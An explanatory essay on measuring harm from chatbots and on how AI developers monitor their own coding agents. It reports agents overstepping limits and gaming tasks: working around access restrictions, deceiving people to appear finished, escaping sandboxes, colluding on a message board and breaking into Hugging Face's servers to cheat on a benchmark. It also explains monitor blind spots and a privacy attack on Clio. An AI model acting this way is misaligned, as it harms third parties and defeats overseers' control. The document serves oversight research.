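Anthropic uses Clio, the tool it now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process in which language models do the reading:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups the answers whose numbers are close together.
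3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary. Another model then removes any summary that still contains private information.

Analysts see only the titles, summaries and sizes of the groups. They might learn that 600 conversations were about drafting messages to a former partner, but they could not read any of them. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics, and it identified the right category with 94% accuracy. But recognising a topic is easier than judging whether a chatbot has harmed someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the original tests did not cover questions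 about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

Dropping small groups protects privacy but can hide rare patterns. Suppose Clio analyses 250,000 conversations and drops every group of fewer than 50. A pattern must then occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to form its own group, so dangerous advice given to 20 users would probably go unnoticed. A minimum of 500 would protect privacy better, but it would hide anything rarer than one conversation in 500.

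When Anthropic's safety staff look for misuse, they run Clio without the minimum group sizes, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. They have used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Anthropic can therefore investigate rare problems that its privacy rules would hide from an outside researcher.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

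OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
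| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. The three groups overlap, so adding the shares would count some people twice.

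OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement greatly affect estimates of rare events. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will produce an estimate of 0.23%. If it wrongly flags 0.3% of everyone else, the estimate will be 0.43%. OpenAI did not publish its detectors' sensitivity or false alarm rate with the estimates.

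More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them rated over 1,800 of the models' responses and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. Two raters who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians were judging ChatGPT's answers, so their agreement does not measure how often the detectors were right about a user's condition. Measuring that would require diagnoses of the users, which OpenAI does not have.

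The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any population of 800 million includes many people in distress. OpenAI's clearest claim is its estimate that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% in conversations about mental health or self-harm, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. These figures measure the model's behaviour rather than harm to users, and OpenAI defined what counts as a satisfactory response.

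### Anthropic's study of weakened judgement

Sharma and colleagues, whose finding about users' ratings came up earlier, ran Clio on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They defined three categories:

- Reality distortion: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
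- Action distortion: the user hands over important personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. The most common severe rating was for potential for reality distortion, at about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe ratings in the other two categories were rarer, but each still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a mental health crisis.

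Averages over all conversations hide large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software accounted for roughly 40% of Claude's use, so an increase in coding's share could lower the overall rate without making Claude safer for people asking about relationships.

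The researchers checked the larger model against human ratings, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass. The screening model also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on. The rates are therefore approximate, but they are more reliable than counts based on Clio's group titles, which Anthropic warns tend to overstate harm. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, and a correct answer given without hedging may end up under "overconfidence". The ratings avoided this by including "none" as an option.

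Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talked about cannot explain all of the increase. A change in who submits ratings might explain it. For example, users might rate 1,000 conversations, of which 400 contain plain mistakes and 30 are worrying. If a better model avoids 300 of those mistakes and the users who would have reported them send no rating, the total falls to 700 and the worrying share rises from 3% to 4.3%, although the number of worrying conversations is still 30.

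Thumbs-up ratings are a poor guide to harm here, as they were for flattery. Users gave above-average ratings even when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only in cases like those where users acted on Claude's words and regretted it.

### Why a conversation is not an outcome

Sharma and colleagues could seldom see what users did after a conversation. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018%, signs that the user regretted an action. Both figures are probably too low. Someone who sends a message drafted by Claude and loses a friend over it may never mention this to Claude, or may mention it in a new conversation, which the study would have examined separately.

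Counts of worrying conversations can also rise while people are getting better help. OpenAI's 0.15% includes people who tell ChatGPT about a suicide plan, whether or not they then call a helpline. If ChatGPT became better at persuading people to seek help, and more of them confided in it as a result, the share could rise while deaths fell. A falling share could mean that people in danger had moved to another chatbot.

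### Surveys and trials

Researchers can survey chatbot users about their well-being and repeat the survey later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports two surveys, about a year apart, of users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

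A dropout rate like this can hide much of the harm. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users become lonelier over the year, and that 20% of them return for the second survey, compared with 40% of the rest. Researchers would hear from 40 lonelier users and 320 others, and would conclude that 11% became lonelier when the true figure is 20%. The survey could also overstate the harm, if unhappy users are more eager to talk about it. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it depends on assumptions about why people dropped out. A survey also cannot easily separate the effect of chatbots on lonely people from the tendency of lonely people to use chatbots.

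A randomised trial can separate the two. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

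By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Every condition involved a chatbot, so something else, such as the season or a holiday, could have caused both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This is the trial's most alarming result, but it is only a correlation. Participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, and some may well have chatted longer because they were lonely.

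The comparisons between conditions are stronger evidence, because people were assigned to them at random. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on any topic they chose, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users did slightly better than text users, though this advantage disappeared with heavy use. However, Fang and colleagues adjusted for the time each person spent, which the conditions affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and text users 4.4. Adjusting for this can bring back some of the bias that randomisation removes.

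*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a 2026 randomised trial, shows the value of a comparison group. Over a university semester, loneliness fell faster among participants who used an AI well-being tool, but it also fell among those who did not. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited the tool with the whole improvement.

Trials of this size cannot detect rare harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% a week, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania. The participants, who averaged five minutes a day, also differ from the people who cause most concern. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed over three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Researchers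 would need to recruit those users specifically, and could not ethically assign other people to use a chatbot in the same way.

### Complaints, court cases and health records

Complaints miss much of this harm, as they did with flattery. In Anthropic's study, most users who had acted on a false belief went on believing it. Relatives may notice sooner, but they seldom have access to the conversations.

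A lawsuit can connect a user's conversations to what happened to them, since a court can order the company to produce the conversations and the user's family can give evidence about the outcome. Denver7 mentions one such case, in which a family sued over ChatGPT's role in a boy's death. Court cases can establish in detail how a chatbot failed one person, but they are slow, concern only the gravest harms, and do not show how many similar conversations ended safely.

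Hospital records would include an admission for psychosis whether or not anyone blamed a chatbot. But they do not normally show which chatbot a patient used or for how long. Researchers would have to match these records to chatbot usage records and compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots little. Stein and Dunlop cite the FDA's monitoring of how drugs affect whole populations as a precedent. When they wrote in 2024, companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes.

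Matching of this kind is feasible on a small scale. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked 425 people's ChatGPT histories to records of their work on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The consent form mentioned connecting responses to "prior research records" but did not name the ChatGPT histories. A study using medical records should be more explicit. Anthropic can do some linking itself, since it tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude use and may compare what they say over time.

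### Who defines and publishes the harm

OpenAI decided what counts as a sign of distress and as a good response, built the detectors, and chose which results to publish. It also warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so outsiders may be unable to tell a real improvement from a change in definition. Anthropic's study used Claude models to judge conversations with Claude. This makes the study less technically independent, because a Claude model might overlook flattery it would have produced itself. The human ratings offer some protection, but the study's own authors supplied that check.

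Both companies deserve credit for publishing figures that reflect badly on their products, but outsiders still cannot know what the companies measured but did not publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages developers from releasing usage data even when the public would benefit.

### Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study its usage data: a lab at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot, which the company believes was the first of its kind. Each group wrote its own questions, which Anthropic ran through Clio on about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that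 affects others or is hard to undo.

The contracts gave the research groups a good deal of managerial independence by limiting Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and leaving the groups free to publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and used its own model to do it. Its staff also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the group summaries in each study, and withheld all results for one Oxford question because they suspected that its wording had produced misleading answers. They may have been right, but the Oxford researchers could not read the conversations to check. Each study used a single random sample, so none could follow users over time.

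Giving outsiders more access increases the risk to privacy. Anthropic hired specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results, and in two weeks they identified nobody. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered a target's medical history in up to 65% of cases by planting their own conversations in a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical conversations.

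Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the live system, because the attacker would not know when sampling was happening and the planted conversations would have to get through random selection and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers involved in a study, or their acquaintances, might know enough to try. They want mathematical guarantees of privacy instead of layers of filters. Their experiment shows that the filters can fail, but it does not measure how likely an attack on the live system is to succeed. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies, which will make rare harms even harder for outsiders to find.

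### Data donation and European law

Researchers can ask users for their conversations instead of depending on the company. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used histories that 300 ChatGPT users obtained this way and donated. With donated histories, researchers can choose their own definition of harm, read months of a person's conversations, ask the donor what happened next, and publish their findings without OpenAI's approval.

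Users who donate their chats differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who declined. They also tended to report lower well-being. A study of donors could therefore overstate how common distress is among all users.

Donated conversations may also reveal more than the donor intended. A rare illness or an unusual job can identify someone even after their name is removed, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) investigates what AI systems can infer about people from such histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, removing names and contact details on the donor's own device before upload. The researchers will not publish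 the conversations, and other academics must apply to see a subset and agree not to identify anyone. These precautions make a leak less likely and less damaging, but the conversations often discuss relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part.

European platform law may soon give researchers a way to get conversation data without relying on volunteers. Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its first such designation of an AI chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that from January 2027 vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study "systemic risks", which can include risks to minors and to mental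 well-being. Other researchers will have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is little help when the conversations are private.

It is unclear whether the law will cover the conversations most relevant to measuring harm. The designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, and someone confiding in the chatbot may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it.

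Giving governments the conversations directly would be a worse solution. Stein and Dunlop warn that official scanning of people's chats would restrict political freedom, and they favour giving access to vetted researchers instead. Those researchers would still receive only the data OpenAI holds. They would have to ask users to find out whether a worrying conversation was followed by a hospital admission or a call to a friend.

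## How OpenAI watches its own coding agents

AI developers seldom learn what chatbot users do after a conversation ends. They can learn much more about a coding agent that runs on their own computers, because the record includes the agent's actions as well as its words. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. A programmer gives it a goal, such as repairing a failing test, and the agent searches the code, changes a line, runs the test, reads the error and tries again, often for many steps without asking anyone. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and a session is everything from the programmer's request to the agent's last step.

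OpenAI's staff use coding agents, including the company's own Codex, to help build its models. By September 2026 its researchers were running them throughout the day, often several at once, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's systems could by then carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Because OpenAI both develops and deploys these agents, and its own employees use them, outsiders would rarely notice if one misbehaved. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the agents can reach some company systems, read the code behind safeguards and, in some cases, try to change it.

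### What the monitor read and who saw the alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored its own coding agents. After a session ended, another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole conversation, including the tool calls, their results, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The monitor looked for conduct that conflicted with the user's intent or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level and alerted staff. The Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation teams reviewed the cases it escalated. They did not review sessions that raised no suspicion, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they saw.

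An agent's chain of thought can matter as much as its actions. Suppose an agent deletes a log file. It might have reasoned that the disk was full, or that the log would expose a failed test. The tool call is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who saw only the call could not tell which one to investigate.

The record also includes some outcomes, since a tool's output can confirm that a file was deleted. Later effects are harder to observe. If an agent writes code with a subtle flaw, every test may pass before the session ends, and the flaw may not cause damage until months later.

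Reviewing sessions after they end, which researchers call offline monitoring, cannot prevent the first harmful action. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a four-hour session and the review takes the full 30 minutes, staff will hear of it four hours and twenty minutes later. OpenAI said a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security, and that it might eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

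### The first five months

By March the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. If the total was 20 million sessions, that is about one session in 20,000.

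OpenAI concluded that its agents were too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, but it found no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error, tried several ways around it, and eventually chose an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI found that its standing instructions had encouraged such workarounds. After it rewrote them, similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

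METR, the non-profit that took part in Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers, reached a less reassuring conclusion about the leading companies' agents. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Like OpenAI, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

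"Routinely" is hard to reconcile with one alert in 20,000, but the two claims have different denominators. Most requests to a coding agent are probably mundane. If only 1% of 20 million sessions involved hard tasks, and all the moderate alerts came from those, the rate among them would be one in 200, which is still not routine. The remaining gap could mean that OpenAI's threshold for a moderate alert is high, or that the monitor missed a lot.

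### Why matching employees' reports proves little

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor missed little was that it had flagged every incident employees reported separately. It had also found incidents that nobody reported.

This isn't strong evidence, because employees report the incidents they notice rather than a random sample. Suppose 100 incidents occur, 20 of them blatant and 80 subtle. The monitor catches all the blatant ones and a quarter of the subtle ones, 40 in total, so its true sensitivity is 40%. Employees notice and report ten incidents, all blatant. The monitor has caught all ten, so comparing it with the reports gives an estimated sensitivity of 100%.

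*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, makes the same objection. The comparison is still useful, because a monitor that missed incidents obvious to a busy programmer would have a serious flaw. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many incidents the monitor missed in real use.

### What no top-level alerts can prove

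Zero top-level alerts in tens of millions of sessions sounds close to proof that serious misconduct is absent. Statisticians have a shortcut for such results called the rule of three, which also gave the number of violation-free school days that Austin would need. If none of n randomly sampled sessions shows a problem, then with 95% confidence

true rate < 3/n

The rule comes from calculating how common a problem could be and still be absent from the sample. If each session independently has a probability p of containing the problem, the chance that n sessions contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, suppose a careful reviewer reads 1,000 sessions and finds no sabotage. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, and a higher rate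 would make that chance even smaller.

With 20 million sessions, the bound is 0.15 serious incidents per million. Another 20 million sessions under the same conditions should then contain fewer than three on average. But this assumes that the monitor recognises every serious incident. If it catches only some of them, the rate of detected incidents is the true rate multiplied by the sensitivity, and the bound becomes

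true rate < 3/(n × sensitivity)

| Sensitivity | Upper bound per million sessions | Upper bound in 20 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 6 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 30 |
| 1% | 15 | 300 |

A monitor with 1% sensitivity that reads 20 million sessions supports the same bound as a perfect reviewer who reads 200,000. If the sensitivity is zero, reading more sessions doesn't improve the bound. The bound here depends on sensitivity to scheming, which could be far lower than sensitivity to careless mistakes such as continuing past an error message, because a scheming model would presumably try not to look suspicious.

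The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. OpenAI releases new models every few months, and millions of uneventful sessions with one model are weak evidence about how the next one will behave.

Companies therefore try to measure sensitivity by planting transcripts that contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might attempt. If the monitor catches all of 60 planted attacks, then by the rule of three its miss rate for similar attacks is probably below 3/60, or 5%. OpenAI reported that its monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but noted that the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

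A high score for the monitor can also hide attacks that are missed later in the process. Suppose it flags 90 of 100 planted attacks, an automatic filter then discards 30 of those, and human reviewers treat 45 of the remaining 60 as serious. The whole system has caught 45% of the attacks, but the company could truthfully report 90%. The GovAI study criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag planted attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. It asks companies to publish the share caught at each stage, the delay before detection and the coverage of each type of use. As far as its authors knew, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about their offline monitoring.

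OpenAI has since begun to publish individual cases under a voluntary scheme. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced the scheme in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports are useful for learning how agents go wrong, but nobody can calculate a monitor's sensitivity from them because they include only cases that somebody found.

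### Coverage depends on what is counted

OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later made an outside estimate of the share of agent traffic eligible for monitoring on and before 21 July 2026. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports their figure of 99.2% for Codex. For agents that staff ran through the Responses API, which lets programs call OpenAI's models directly, their estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. This second estimate covers only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

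These estimates do not show that OpenAI's figure was false, because the company was describing coding agents in March and the lowest estimates concern a broader class of agents four months later. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) gave the range of 75% to 94% for internal agent traffic from the stronger models but did not mention the 99.2% for Codex.

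A combined coverage figure would depend on the share of sessions that use Codex. If, for example, the monitor covers 99.2% of Codex sessions and 80% of the others, overall coverage is 95.4% when Codex accounts for four in five sessions and 89.6% when it accounts for half. A company's overall coverage could therefore fall just because its staff moved from one tool to another.

Measured coverage also depends on what is counted. Suppose staff run 1,000 sessions, and the monitor reads 999 that have 20 actions each but misses a research job with 5,000 actions. It has covered 99.9% of sessions but only about 80% of actions. Counting actions still gives a spelling correction in a comment the same weight as a change to who can open a database. Bespoke setups may be a tiny part of the total and still include some of the riskiest work, since people often build them for jobs that the standard tools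 do not allow.

Incomplete coverage also makes the absence of alerts weaker evidence that no incidents occurred. If a monitor covers 90% of sessions and the whole process catches 45% of the incidents in them, it catches about 40% of all incidents, assuming incidents are equally common in the uncovered sessions. "Eligible" traffic is what the system is supposed to examine, and it may examine less than that. Checking this requires a count of all the company's model use from a source other than the monitor's own logs.

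### Using one model to watch another

OpenAI used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models. The two may share faults, since models from one company are trained in similar ways on similar data. The same objection applied when Claude models judged conversations with Claude. A worse possibility is that a model with hidden goals would recognise them in another model and not report them. The IEEE standard's advice to test any shared tool for errors is especially important when the tool is nearly the same as the software it examines.

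OpenAI's researchers have replied that the strongest available model is usually the best at detecting problems, and that in practice several monitors, including older models, review each session. They add that most of the misconduct they see comes from agents fixating on completing the task, so there is no obvious reason to expect a monitor to protect the agent.

A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches incidents the first one misses. Suppose a new monitor misses 20% of serious incidents and an older one misses 30%. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 6%. If the older model misses everything the newer one misses, the pair will still miss 20%, and the second monitor will add cost without catching anything more. Older models from the same company may well miss many of the same incidents as the new one. OpenAI could measure this by planting incidents and counting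 how many get past both. A competitor's model would probably overlap less, but OpenAI would have to let it read internal work.

Human review is only a partial solution. Reviewers can dismiss false alarms and judge intent, but if they see only the sessions a monitor flags, they cannot catch what it misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would help find common faults but would do little to find rare ones. If reviewers found no faults in 3,000 sessions, the rate would probably be below 0.1%, which could still mean as many as 20,000 incidents in 20 million sessions.

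OpenAI has since added other kinds of checks. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring that come before the human response. The first is activation probes, small programs that look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes internally. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow. Probes are a useful addition because they do not depend on another language model's reading of the text, though OpenAI still builds and tests them itself. OpenAI also audits its current internal traffic.

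The model-based reviewers still need readable reasoning. In August 2026, weeks after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would expand its chain-of-thought monitoring. METR had found that the most advanced models of early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

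That advantage may not last. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines two warning signs at OpenAI: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how far it can control what it writes. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The sensitivity OpenAI measured on this year's models may therefore overstate the sensitivity on next year's.

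### What METR could see at four companies

Nearly all these figures come from OpenAI. The broadest outside look at how AI companies watch their own agents is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

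METR asked whether the agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running despite a determined effort to shut it down. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months as the agents improved.

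The terms gave METR more freedom than its earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its unpublished information could appear in the public one. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

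A company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and withdrawn. New York employers had much the same option when they paid for a bias audit and kept it private. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

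METR acknowledges that these arrangements affected its work. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

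By the IEEE standard, METR's technical independence was good, because it used many of its own tests and had not built the models. Its managerial independence was partial, because the companies controlled what it could disclose about them. Its financial independence is also mixed. METR says that AI companies have given it access and tokens, so it can use models for free that it would otherwise pay for. A company could withdraw both, and METR could not easily replace them.

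The later study of OpenAI's monitoring had stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. Cross notes that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The testing found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. They could do so without publishing any sensitive details if OpenAI gave them access again.

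## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the outside inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well agents can attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments set up to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face to look for a way to cheat on the test.

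Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research later studied the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to tests of this kind.

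No customer was using these agents. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards against hacking. The incident is still relevant to monitoring running systems because the agents were acting on another company's live servers. Developers also test their strongest models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, so a model can harm outsiders before there is any product to monitor.

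### Who noticed what, and when

| Date (2026) | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | OpenAI has described no response |
| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
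| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI staff found that they had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
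| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident |

Hugging Face stopped the agents within two days of their first command on its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which language models sort through security alerts. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its response over the weekend of the attack was slower than it wanted. OpenAI's alert came almost eight days after the agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own network.

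Hugging Face could recognize the attack more easily in one respect, because nobody there expected agents to be attacking its servers. OpenAI had told its agents to attack software as part of a test, so staff who traced a hacking alert to that test might reasonably have taken it for a false alarm.

Accounts of what OpenAI's staff knew have changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) covered a talk that OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in early August. It reported that staff did not notice for weeks that the agents were colluding, and did not realise that the agents had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced the attack. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that one team had seen the warning signs in late May, about two weeks after the agents' first message, and that its own alert on 19 July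 had started the investigation. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, while OpenAI's report has 17 July.

The newspaper describes a failure to notice the problem. OpenAI later said that some employees had noticed it, but that the on-call staff let the test continue and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that the agents were communicating. Better detectors would help people notice such a problem, but would not help much if they then failed to understand it or act on it.

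### Belief in the sandbox

OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident and considered it secure. After the July outage, staff removed the exposed credentials and closed the routes that the agents had used. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which seemed to confirm this. But an agent reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

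Blocked attempts are weak evidence of isolation when agents are searching for a way out. The rule of three assumes that each trial has the same chance of failure. Here, thousands of agents could try different routes, and the first to succeed could tell the rest.

A configuration check could confirm that the known routes were closed, but only evidence of what the agents were doing could show whether they had found another. OpenAI had plenty of this evidence but no monitor reading the sessions. The messages were on its own servers, and the agents did not disguise their reactions in their chains of thought. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

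### What OpenAI's usual monitoring would have caught

OpenAI monitored chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In early experiments, the company's auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers get, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold.

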